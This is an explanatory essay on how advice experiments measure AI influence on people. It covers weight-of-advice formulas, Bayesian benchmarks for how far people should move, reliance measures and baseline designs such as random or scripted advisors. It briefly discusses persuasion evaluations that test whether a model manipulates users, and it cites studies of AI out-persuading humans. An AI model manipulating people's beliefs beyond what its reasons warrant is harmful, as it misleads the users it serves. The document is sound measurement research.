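# Scripted and random advisors as baselines for measuring AI social influence

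## What an advice experiment measures

Advice experiments study how people change an answer after an advisor recommends a different one. Participants see a recommendation from a person, a program, or something that only appears to be a program, and then give a final answer. Psychologists designed these experiments to study human advice, and researchers now also use them to measure how much AI systems influence their users. Such influence is not a fault in itself. Changing an answer as far as the advisor's reasons and known reliability warrant is justified updating. Changing it further because an advisor gave the advice is deference, which is hard to distinguish from justified updating.

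In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played the manager of a city for a university course assignment. In one task, participants read about earlier grant programmes and forecast how many applications a new one would attract. They then saw a second figure, labelled as coming from an AI system, and could revise their forecast. Suppose a participant first forecasts 100, sees an AI figure of 160, and revises to 124. At least four explanations fit this shift of 24 applications.

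The participant may have learned from a good source. In the first block of the game, average error fell from 69.4 before advice to 45.6 after it, so the figures seem to have been worth attending to. (Some of that gain may have come from simply thinking twice, since no group went without advice.)

Or people may have adjusted their answers because the advice was labeled "AI". *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites an earlier finding that people adjust less toward information when experimenters call it statistical than when they call the same information human. A label can evidently increase or reduce the adjustment, regardless of the figure itself.

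A third possibility is anchoring, in which a person's estimate moves toward a number simply because they have just seen it. Someone wavering between 100 and 130 sees 160, and the upper end starts to look more plausible. Any other large number might have had the same effect.

Finally, the participant may have wanted to please the experimenter. Showing a recommendation and then asking for the answer again suggests fairly strongly that the researcher expects a revision. Liu and Sinchaisri's scoring worked against this, because three-quarters of each round's score depended on the accuracy of the final forecast, but the hint may still have influenced participants.

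No AI produced the figure. The researchers fixed every recommendation in advance and labeled it "enterprise AI", "personal AI" or "human expert", so the participants were not responding to the skill of a working AI system.

### The judge-advisor procedure

Liu and Sinchaisri's game is a version of the judge-advisor procedure, the standard design in this field. The participant (the "judge") gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI. Of those 22, 20 took a first answer before showing the advice, and 7 used a simulated AI.

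*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports a typical experiment with a machine advisor. The 89 participants watched a display of blue and orange pixels and marked on a slider what proportion they thought was each colour. They then saw a bot's estimate on a second slider, answered again, and were shown the true proportion. Participants who get this feedback can learn how reliable they and the advisor are, whereas participants who get none have only the description of the advisor to go on. How far participants are justified in changing their answers therefore differs between the two designs, even if the advice is identical.

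*The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) lists many other variations. Only some researchers pay participants for accuracy. The advice may come from a live partner, from an earlier participant's answers, or from the experimenter, who can then control how often the advisor agrees with the judge.

The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first answer to advice that the participant covers:

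weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

For the forecaster above, this is (124 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 24/60 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the participant adopted it fully.

A weight of 0.4 is ordinary. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the experimenters' description suggested a low-quality advisor, 0.37 when the description was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested a high-quality advisor. Bailey and colleagues compare these figures with a benchmark of 0.5, because averaging two independent, imperfect estimates usually reduces error, and conclude that people tend to underuse advice. That conclusion is reasonable for a competent advisor, but the correct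 weight depends on how accurate the advisor is compared with the participant. If the participant knew the advice came from a random number generator, 0.39 would be far too high.

Bailey and colleagues also report that only the advisor's perceived accuracy, not its actual accuracy, uniquely predicted how far people moved. The evidence for this contrast is limited, because they could code actual accuracy for only 35% of their effects and left it out of the analysis that compared the predictors.

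The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and erratic when the two are close. A participant who starts at 158, sees 160 and ends at 154 has barely changed the forecast, yet gets a weight of −2. Woo notes that about 95% of final answers fall between the first answer and the advice, and that researchers often discard or cap the rest. Bailey and colleagues point out that setting the weight to zero whenever someone moves away from the advice guarantees a positive average, which biases the results toward finding that people take advice.

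Averages can also mislead about what individuals do. Love and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30%. The mean weight is 0.3, but this person never once compromised. (Most of their own participants did compromise.)

The method of averaging can change which advisor ranks as most influential. Liu and Sinchaisri found mean weights of 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert when they averaged within each participant first. When they instead fitted one weight to all rounds together, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first answer, the figures were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, moving the enterprise AI from last place to first. Neither ranking is very reliable, because the differences were small enough to be due to chance and each label appeared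 on different tasks in a fixed order.

### Two-option questions and opinions

Many decisions don't have answers on a scale. For a question with two options, the nearest counterpart is the switch rate, which *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines as the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the participant switches to the AI's answer. If a participant and an advisor disagree on 15 questions and the participant switches on 6, the switch rate is 0.4. Researchers count only disagreements because participants rarely change a first answer that matches the AI's. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), they did so in just 6 of 375 cases.

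The switch rate doesn't capture changes in confidence that don't lead to a switch. A participant who keeps the same answer but goes from 90% sure to 55% sure counts as unmoved, despite being influenced a good deal. Woo therefore asks for confidence with each answer and measures influence as the average change in confidence after agreement minus the average change after disagreement. If confidence rises by 8 points when the advisor agrees and falls by 12 when it disagrees, the advisor's influence is 20 points.

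When a question has a right answer, researchers can also classify switches by whether the advice was correct. *Adjust for Trust* counts switching to a wrong AI answer as over-reliance and failing to switch to a right one as under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis similarly treat reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. These are useful measures of performance, but they do not measure whether a person was justified in changing their answer. The better-calibrated assistant in *Adjust for Trust* was right 71% of the time. A participant who knows this and is otherwise guessing has good reason to follow it, and will sometimes end up with a wrong answer despite having reasoned well.

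Influence on opinions is even harder to measure. Researchers typically ask for a rating from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation and record the difference, so someone who goes from 70 to 55 has moved 15 points. There is usually no advised number, so researchers can't calculate what fraction of the distance to it the person moved, and there is often no correct answer to check the ratings against.

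*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) used both kinds of measure in one experiment. The 407 participants read about a fictional city facing floods, decided whether to approve a risk budget that experts had recommended, and rated their confidence in the experts. An assistant running on the language model GPT-5.4 then presented counterarguments that the researchers had written beforehand, and the participants answered both questions again. In every condition, most of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it.

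Yazan and colleagues had every participant talk to an assistant that argued against the experts, so the results cannot show how many people would have changed their minds after reading the same arguments on a plain page. Nor can they show whether the arguments justified a change of mind, because the scenario was designed so that neither the experts nor the assistant held the correct answer. Confidence and decisions also responded differently to changes in the assistant's style. Giving it a warm tone, or having it frame its points around the participant's job or hobbies, reduced the shift in confidence but had no detectable effect on decisions, so a researcher who recorded only decisions would have missed the reduction.

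### Informational and normative influence

The distinction between justified updating and deference resembles an older one in social psychology. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) defined informational influence as accepting what another person provides as evidence about reality, and normative influence as the pressure to meet the positive expectations of others or of oneself.

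Deutsch and Gerard's experiment adapted Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which a participant judges the length of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and watched lights that supposedly showed the choices of three other participants. A hidden accomplice controlled the lights. The students made an average of 5.92 errors towards the false answers, compared with fewer than one for people who judged the lines alone in Asch's work. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this largely to informational influence, although they conceded that many students had not realised their answers were anonymous. When they offered theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, so that each student had teammates to let down, the average rose to 12.47.

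The mapping fails on both sides because informational influence describes why a person moves, whereas justification concerns how far. Someone who sincerely believes a chatbot is always right and adopts its every figure is under informational influence, but moves much too far if the chatbot is known to be wrong half the time. The students behind the partitions, meanwhile, had some reason to give weight to three people who apparently agreed, since they had no way of knowing that the lights were false.

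Normative influence can also keep people from changing their answers. When students first wrote their own answer on a signed sheet they knew would go to the experimenter, errors in the anonymous condition fell from 5.92 to 1.38. Even writing it privately on an erasable pad reduced errors to 3.90. The wish to look consistent protected these students from bad information, but it would also have kept them from learning from a good advisor.

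The judge-advisor procedure nearly always records a first answer, so it probably makes people move less toward the advice than they would if they simply read it and then decided. Woo cites supporting evidence that people still favour their own opinion when nobody asks for a first answer, but less strongly.

Deutsch and Gerard thought that a "measuring or computing machine" could change a person's judgement in much the same way as other people do, but that its influence could hardly be called normative. This seems right for a ruler, but less obviously so for a chatbot that greets its user and praises the question. With either, participants may still be influenced by what they think the experimenter expects.

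### What to compare an advisor with

Since movement alone is so ambiguous, researchers need to compare it with something, most simply a group that gets no advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisors as more convincing than human ones, but their donation decisions did not differ between AI advice, human advice and no advice. Without the no-advice group, researchers could easily have credited both kinds of advisor with an effect on donations that neither had.

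A no-advice group cannot separate the four explanations, however, because it removes the information, the label, the number and the hint all at once. More selective comparisons remove only some of these. A null advisor gives recommendations that carry no information about the right answer. A random advisor is a null advisor whose recommendations are drawn by chance, whether or not participants know it. A scripted advisor gives messages that the researchers wrote in advance, the same for everyone in a condition. A scripted advisor is not necessarily a null one, because scripted advice can be good, as the falling error rates in Liu and Sinchaisri suggest.

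In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden human produces some or all of the behaviour that participants attribute to a machine. A confederate is a human or machine that acts for the experimenter while appearing to be an ordinary participant or partner. Studies of persuasive conversations may use a placebo condition, which matches the treatment in form or length but leaves out its persuasive content. For example, participants might have a chat of equal length on an unrelated subject.

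Randomly assigning the advice also lets researchers measure its influence without collecting a first answer. Suppose half the participants see advice of 130 and the other half see 160, and their final answers average 112 and 124. The advice differs by 30 and the average answers by 12, so the pass-through, the share of the assigned difference that shows up in final answers, is 0.4.

These choices also matter outside psychology. To judge the risk a model poses, AI developers and outside testers run persuasion evaluations, which measure how far it can change people's beliefs or actions. A large shift could mean that the model manipulates people or that it gives them good reasons.

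Suppose the AI's reasons and track record warranted a move of 15 from the forecaster who moved by 24. The other 9 would be unjustified, and some of that might be deference and some anchoring or politeness. No experiment observes the 15 directly. Researchers can try to calculate it from the accuracy of the participant and the advisor, or they can measure how far people move toward an advisor whose advice is worthless. In the second approach, participants may have good reason to follow the advice if they don't know it is worthless, and may treat it very differently from a real AI's advice if they do. Researchers need a comparison that removes the good reasons for moving without changing anything else, and this is difficult to find.

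## Working out how much a person should move

For questions with right answers, researchers can calculate how far a piece of advice should move someone's answer if they know how accurate the participant and the advisor are and how often the two make the same mistakes. They can then compare this benchmark with how far participants actually moved. But participants rarely know these accuracies, so someone can reason well and still miss the benchmark.

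### Numerical estimates

Suppose a participant J (for "judge") and an advisor A estimate the same quantity. Let σ_J and σ_A be the standard deviations of their errors, which is roughly how far off each usually is. Assume that neither leans towards guessing too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, meaning that one's error gives no clue to the other's. If the participant puts a weight w on the advice and 1 − w on the first answer, the variance of the final answer's error (its standard deviation squared) is

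(1 − w)²σ_J² + w²σ_A²

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when (1 − w)σ_J² = wσ_A². Solving for w gives the best weight on advice:

w = σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_A²)

Bednarik and Schultze (2015) reach the same result in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* by finding the true value that would make the two estimates most likely.

With σ_J = 30 and σ_A = 40, the best weight is 900 / (900 + 1,600) = 0.36, so the forecaster who started at 100 and saw an AI figure of 160 should have finished at about 122. The forecaster's actual answer of 124, a weight of 0.4, was nearly right. The earlier example supposed a warranted move of only 15, which would require the AI's error variance to be three times the forecaster's.

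Small departures from the best weight barely increase the error. The typical error is 24.0 at the best weight of 0.36, 24.1 at 0.4 and 25.0 at 0.5, compared with 30 for someone who ignores the advice. The error doesn't get back up to 30 until the weight reaches 0.72. A person could defer quite a lot and still end up more accurate than before, so a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that nobody deferred.

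Misjudging one's own ability reduces accuracy more. Bednarik and Schultze consider a participant who overrates their accuracy relative to the advisor's by a factor of three (in variance). In the example, this person would give the advice a weight of only 0.16 and have a typical error of 26.0, which is larger than if they had averaged the two figures.

The formula doesn't apply to a null advisor. It assumes that advice centres on the true answer to each question, and random numbers don't. A researcher who enters the spread of a random advisor's errors will get a positive weight, even though the right weight is zero.

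Independence is the other assumption to check. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the best weight becomes

w = (σ_J² − ρσ_Jσ_A) / (σ_J² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Jσ_A)

The more the errors overlap, the less a weaker advisor can add. For the forecaster, the figures are:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on advice | Typical error at best weight | Typical error at 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
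| 0.5 | 0.23 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 30.0 | 31.5 |

At a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the observed weight of 0.4 goes from nearly right to almost twice what it should be. At 0.75, someone who treats the errors as independent does worse than someone who never saw the advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. Their example is a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI recommendation already takes account of a test result, and so counts it twice. They show mathematically that such double-counting can make an informative AI harmful to decisions, particularly when the AI is weak and its information overlaps moderately with the person's.

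The overlap in people's errors varies widely between tasks. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, measured how often two randomly paired estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth, which should happen half the time if errors are independent and unbiased. The rate was 49% for one set of questions, 9% for another and 1% for a third, where nearly everyone erred in the same direction. When two people are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 however much their errors overlap, but using it helps much less when the overlap is high. Researchers can estimate the overlap for their own questions by comparing the AI's errors with those of a group that gets no advice.

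### Two-option questions

For a question with two options, let c be the probability that the participant's first answer is right and q the probability that the advisor is right, and again assume independent errors. The two can disagree in only two ways. Either the participant is right and the advisor wrong, with probability c(1 − q), or the participant is wrong and the advisor right, with probability (1 − c)q. After a disagreement, the probability that the participant's own answer is right is therefore

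c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q]

If c is 0.6 and q is 0.7, then out of 100 questions, only the participant is right on 18 and only the advisor is right on 28. They disagree on those 46 questions, and the participant is right on 18 of them, or 39%.

Switching makes the participant more likely to be right when this probability is below one half, which means c(1 − q) < (1 − c)q. The cq terms cancel, leaving c < q. A participant who wants to be right should switch only if the advisor is more accurate than they are. When q is 0.5 the formula reduces to c, so a disagreement with a coin-flipping advisor should change neither the answer nor the participant's confidence in it.

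Because confidence differs between questions, a participant may do best to switch on some and not on others. Suppose a participant is 90% sure on half the questions and 55% sure on the rest, and the advisor is right 70% of the time on both. When the advisor disagrees, the participant should keep the 90% answers and switch on the 55% ones, which means switching on 59% of disagreements. A researcher who used only the participant's average accuracy, 72.5%, would conclude that all of those switches were mistakes. Researchers can avoid this error by asking participants how confident they are on each question.

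Confidence also matters when participants are guessing. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that if neither the person nor the AI has any information, every level of reliance performs about equally badly. Someone with no idea of the answer loses nothing by copying a random advisor, so switching to the advisor's answer is weak evidence of deference, and a rise in confidence would be stronger evidence.

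Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected the kind of data this requires in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations). They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. They then gave participants an AI assistant's recommendation, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and let them revise their answers. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases, and their final answers in 66.2%. The AI was right in 76.3% of cases, and most participants would have done better by always following its recommendation.

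Participants moved too little from some starting points and too far from others. Kovach and colleagues told half the participants that the assistant correctly identified about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. An "over 21" recommendation was therefore about 2.8 times (0.83 / 0.30) as likely for someone over 21 as for someone under 21, and by Bayes' rule it should have multiplied a participant's odds by that amount. Someone who started at a 45% chance that the person was over 21 should have gone to about 69%, but participants near that starting point moved only about 8 points. Someone who started at 2.5% should have gone to about 7%, but participants whose first answers were 10% or less, averaging 2.5%, went to 32%.

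By this calculation people moved too little when unsure and too far when sure. There is a more charitable reading of the second result. Participants typically gave a first answer within four seconds, and someone who has clicked near zero that quickly may have good reason not to take their own figure at face value. (The averages also include the participants who weren't told the assistant's accuracy.)

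### True accuracy and reasonable belief

In these formulas, q and σ_A can describe either the advisor's true accuracy, which the researcher knows, or the accuracy the participant has reason to expect. In an experiment that misleads people about the advisor, the best response based on true accuracy can be the opposite of the best response based on expected accuracy.

Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions on which this was true. In the test, they lowered its accuracy to 58% by reversing some of its predictions. They attributed the workers' tendency to follow wrong predictions to anchoring bias. Collins (2025) objects in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that the workers were using the information the experimenters had given them,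 and that acting on false information from a credible source isn't a bias.

Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time without help. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the two-option formula gives the worker's own answer a 21% chance of being correct after a disagreement, so the worker should switch. If the AI is right only 58% of the time, that chance rises to 52%, and the worker should not switch. If the worker reasonably believes the AI is 85% accurate when it is actually 58% accurate, switching every time is a mistake given the AI's true accuracy but reasonable given what the worker believes.

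The same applies to random advice presented as the work of a competent AI. A forecaster who reasonably expects σ_A to be about 40 is justified in giving the advice a weight of 0.36, although someone who knew it was random should give it no weight.

True accuracy matters for assessing the harm an AI might do, because it determines whether the advice left people better or worse informed. Deference is defined in terms of the advisor's *known* reliability, so it should be judged by what people could reasonably believe about the advisor. If people were misled about that reliability, comparing their movement with the advisor's true accuracy measures the success of the deception as well as any deference.

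Reasonable belief is harder to determine, and telling participants the advisor's accuracy helps less than one might expect. Kovach and colleagues told one group that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but at the end that group's average estimate was 68%, almost the same as the 67% from the group that was told nothing. Some participants may have forgotten the figure or trusted their own experience more.

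Researchers can instead ask participants for their beliefs during the experiment, though a stated belief can still be unreasonable. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants rated the AI's accuracy from 0 to 100 before and after each trial.

To judge whether beliefs are reasonable, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) compares them with a Bayesian benchmark for learning from feedback. The benchmark treats a participant's initial belief as though it came from S earlier trials. If that belief is p, the updated belief should be

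(S × p + times right) / (S + times right + times wrong)

Suppose a participant expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, S is 10, and the AI is actually flipping coins. After ten rounds of feedback, five of them right, the participant's belief should fall to (8 + 5) / 20 = 65%. A participant who is right 60% of the time alone still has good reason to switch to the AI's answer. If the AI keeps getting half its answers right, the belief reaches 60% only after 20 rounds in total, so following a random advisor can remain reasonable for some time even with honest feedback.

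The answer depends on S, which nobody observes directly. *The Belief Update Gate* uses 10 as its main value and repeats the analysis with 5 and 20. In this example, those two values would give 60% and 70% after ten rounds. Kovach and colleagues argue that when people don't know how an advisor produces its recommendations, there is no unique Bayesian answer without extra assumptions about what those people take the advice to mean.

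A sensible response is to work with a range. If σ_J is 30 and a reasonable participant could expect σ_A to be between 30 and 60, then any weight from 0.2 to 0.5 is defensible. The forecaster's 0.4 is within this range and would not count as deference, whereas a weight of 0.8 would.

### Why people underweight advice

People usually move less than they should according to the formulas, a shortfall psychologists call egocentric discounting. Bailey and colleagues reported this shortfall, and it persists even when advisors are more accurate than participants. In the first experiment of *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), advisors' estimates of distances between cities were off by 43% on average and participants' by 64%, so an ideal participant would have given the advice more than half the weight.

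*Exploring Social Metacognition* (Jaquiery, 2021) reviews the explanations for why people underweight advice and finds objections to most of them. Overconfidence does seem to play a part, but one study found that participants underweighted advice even relative to their own ratings of who was better. When experimenters secretly swapped participants' estimates with the advisor's, participants favoured whichever one was labelled "yours", although their reasons had led them to the other. This counts against the explanation that people favour their own answer because they know the reasons behind it and can't see the advisor's. It also counts against the idea that people anchor on their first estimate.

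Jaquiery thinks discounting advice is a reasonable habit carried over from ordinary life, where advisors may have their own interests, put in little effort or be misunderstood. To test whether the habit could be useful, Jaquiery simulated populations of 1,000 agents that made estimates and took advice from one another. More accurate agents had more offspring, which inherited their weighting of advice. When fewer than 1% of recommendations were badly misleading, the agents came to put 70–80% of the weight on their own estimates, about as much as people do in experiments.

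The simulation shows that a little bad advice can make discounting worthwhile, but not that this is why people discount. The misleading recommendations were extreme, and the agents couldn't notice when a figure was implausible, as a person might. Still, Jaquiery also found in experiments that people adjusted how much advice they took when the chance of a deliberately misleading advisor changed, which fits the explanation.

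Whether discounting advice is a bias depends largely on how it is judged. It is a mistake in most laboratory tasks if the standard is accuracy, because the advice is honest and people would do better by using more of it. It may still be defensible given what participants can reasonably believe, particularly if they suspect that psychologists sometimes deceive them. That defence is much weaker if the experimenter has convincingly shown that the advisor is honest and competent.

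Discounting can also hide deference. A participant who is wary of advice in general might still give it extra weight because it came from an AI. The two effects could cancel out and leave a weight that looks ideal, so a weight at or below the benchmark doesn't rule out deference.

People don't always underweight advice, either. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, but they almost stopped declining once AI advice was available, although the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned no reward, they answered more questions but were correct about a third as often as without the AI. Paying for accuracy reduced the effect but didn't remove it. These participants didn't give their own judgement too much weight, but whether they were unreasonable depends on how good they had reason to think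 the AI was.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Research on human–AI decisions has developed its own measures of whether people rely on advice as they should. The oldest, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, considers only the final answer. A participant who ends up with the AI's wrong answer is counted as over-relying, even if they gave the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's. The measure therefore does not distinguish following advice from happening to agree with it.

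Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that avoid this, and another 10 of the 22 studies used them. *Relative AI reliance* is how often participants switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. In the earlier example, the AI was right in 28 of the 46 disagreements and the participant in the other 18. If the participant switches in 21 of the 28 and keeps their answer in 9 of the 18, relative AI reliance is 75% and relative self-reliance is 50%.

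The two scores need to be read together, because an intervention can raise the first just by making people more compliant. This participant switched 75% of the time when the AI was right and 50% of the time when it was wrong, and the 25-point gap reflects some ability to tell good advice from bad. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, with no gap between their switching rates.

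AI explanations seem to do this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations had a similar effect on how often people followed right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that participants had become better at telling the two apart. Collins noticed the same pattern in Rastogi and colleagues' results, where the conditions that made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones.

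Researchers can estimate similar rates without collecting first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who saw the advice with a control group who didn't. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case and only 25% of the advised group do, the advice removed 15 of a possible 40 percentage points of disagreement, an acceptance rate of 0.375. The paper sets the rate to zero when the advised group moved away from the AI, which can push the average upwards, as it does for the weight of advice.

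Guo and colleagues criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance more fundamentally. If a person does better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself, this suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet if most of their remaining errors come from accepting wrong advice, they are over-relying under the usual definition.

Guo and colleagues measure reliance with what is essentially the switch rate. They then compare participants with two ideal decision-makers. The first knows how likely the participant and the AI each are to be right on each case, given everything visible, and follows whichever is more likely. The second has to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did, but chooses the best cases for it. The gap in performance between the two ideals is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the second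 ideal and the participant is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose the first ideal scores 80%, the second 78% and the participant 72%, and that always following the better of the two sources would score 70%. Guo and colleagues express losses as a share of the 10-point gap between 70% and 80%. The reliance loss is (80 − 78)/10 = 0.2, and the discrimination loss is (78 − 72)/10 = 0.6. This participant relies on the AI about as much as they should and would gain little from a general warning to trust it less.

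Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a second dataset, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from using the participants' judgments as well.

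A later measure of the same kind is how much useful information decisions contain. In the experiment analysed in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. People who had seen the predictions reached only 30%, so they improved but left most of the AI's advantage unused.

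These measures separate two problems that a single weight or switch rate would combine. They don't identify deference, though, because the ideal decision-maker knows the true probabilities, which the participant may have had no chance to learn. If every case is different, a benchmark fitted to the experiment's own data can look almost perfect because it effectively stores the answer to each case. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit from the raw data and a lower limit after grouping similar cases.

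### Opinions without an answer key

None of these calculations works for questions like whether a city should spend more on flood defences or whether eating meat is wrong. Without a correct answer there are no errors to measure, so q and σ_A have no values. It's also unclear what would count as a good track record in moral judgement.

Researchers can handle part of the problem by separating facts from values. Support for flood defences depends partly on how likely people think a flood is, so researchers can ask about that separately, compare the answers with good estimates and apply the formulas above. If an AI persuades people that floods are ten times as likely as they are, any resulting change in their support rests on a false belief. But someone may accept every fact and still change their mind about how to weigh safety against cost, and the formulas can't determine how far they should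 move.

Coherence is a weaker test. Kovach and colleagues checked whether participants moved towards a recommendation rather than away from it, and whether those who started with higher estimates also ended with higher ones. Neither check requires an answer key, so researchers could adapt both to ratings of a policy. But both are very easy to pass. All participants in the study passed the first and 97.3% passed the second. A person who moved 20 points towards whatever any advisor recommended would pass both.

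A more useful standard is that people's opinions shouldn't change because of things irrelevant to the question. If two groups read the same arguments and one moves further because the assistant was friendlier, at least one group has moved by the wrong amount. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a warm tone reduced the shift in people's confidence, which is evidence of this kind of error. We can't tell from this which group was wrong, since the friendlier assistant may have made people too resistant or the neutral one may have made them too compliant.

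Deciding what is irrelevant also takes judgement. Learning that an argument came from an AI should make no difference if the reader can check the argument on the page, but may reasonably matter if it rests on facts the reader can't verify. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by giving every group the same verifiable facts and varying only their apparent source. Any difference in how far the groups move is then hard to justify by the evidence, though how far they should move remains unknown.

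## Choosing the baseline advisor

When researchers can't calculate how far people should move, they can compare people who used the real advisor with a baseline group that had some other experience. The table lists eight such baselines for a study of a live AI advisor. The researcher subtracts the baseline group's average movement from the movement of people who used the AI.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What the difference measures | Question |
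|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | The questions and the act of answering twice | Everything about meeting the advisor, including any hint that the researcher expects a change | Does the advisor change answers at all? |
| Unrelated conversation | Also the act of chatting, and its length | Everything specific to the topic, whether reasons or pressure | Does discussing the topic matter, beyond having a chat? |
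| Static text | The position and, in a well-matched text, the arguments | Replies, tailoring and rapport | Does conversation add anything to reading? |
| Bare assertion without reasons | The source and the position | The reasons and how the advisor delivers them | How much do reasons add once people know the recommendation? |
| Random advice presented as genuine | The label, the format and people's initial beliefs about the advisor | The extra movement that better advice produces | Do people respond to the quality of advice? |
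| Advice disclosed as useless | The format and the recommendation on the screen | The effect of thinking the advice is worth something | How much movement depends on believing in the advisor? |
| The same words under another source label | Every word of the advice | The effect of the label and whatever people infer from it | Does the apparent source matter? |
| Human advisor | The task and the goal | Every difference between the person and the AI, including speed and length | Is the AI more influential than a person doing the same job? |

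*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used two of these baselines together. People rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. Compared with that group, elite competitive debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

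The comparison with debaters didn't control for message length or response speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a second study, the AI led a group of specially coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) slowed their AI to match human advisors, but its messages were still about four times as long. They didn't tell participants who was advising them, yet 94% of those who had the AI recognised it as an AI.

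Whether to match length and speed depends on the research question. Someone assessing the risk of releasing a model should leave it at full speed, because users would encounter it at that speed. Someone asking whether people trust machines more than humans should match everything else as closely as possible.

If the baseline is an unrelated conversation, researchers must also choose its subject, and some subjects may affect people's mood or patience. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers choose placebos inconsistently and recommended averaging over many of them. They used the language model GPT-2 to write 5,000 placebo texts. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary subject, but it can't remove an effect that all the placebo texts share.

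Random advice should lie as far from people's first answers as the real AI's advice does. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that the weight people give to advice varies nonlinearly with this distance. If the random advice is much further away than the real AI's, people may give it less weight for that reason alone. A researcher can avoid this by using the real AI's distances and flipping a coin for the direction.

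### Subtracting one group from another

This example uses invented figures. People rate a proposed road charge from 0 to 100, and the researcher keeps those who start out opposed. An advisor then recommends supporting the charge. Five groups move towards the advisor's side by these averages:

| Group | Average movement | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 1 | – |
| Unrelated chat | 2 | 1 |
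| Bare assertion | 5 | 3 |
| Scripted arguments | 9 | 4 |
| Live model | 12 | 3 |

The no-contact group's ratings rose although nobody tried to persuade them. The researcher selected people who gave low ratings the first time, and some of them will have done so by chance, so their second ratings tend to be a little higher. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The unrelated chat adds 1 point, perhaps by putting people in an agreeable mood. Learning which side the advisor favours adds 3 more, and scripted arguments add another 4. The last 3 points come from replacing the script with a live model, which can answer people's objections but may also produce more text.

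The live model's effect is therefore 11 points compared with no contact, 10 compared with an unrelated chat and 3 compared with scripted arguments. All three figures are correct, so readers can hardly interpret any one of them without knowing its baseline.

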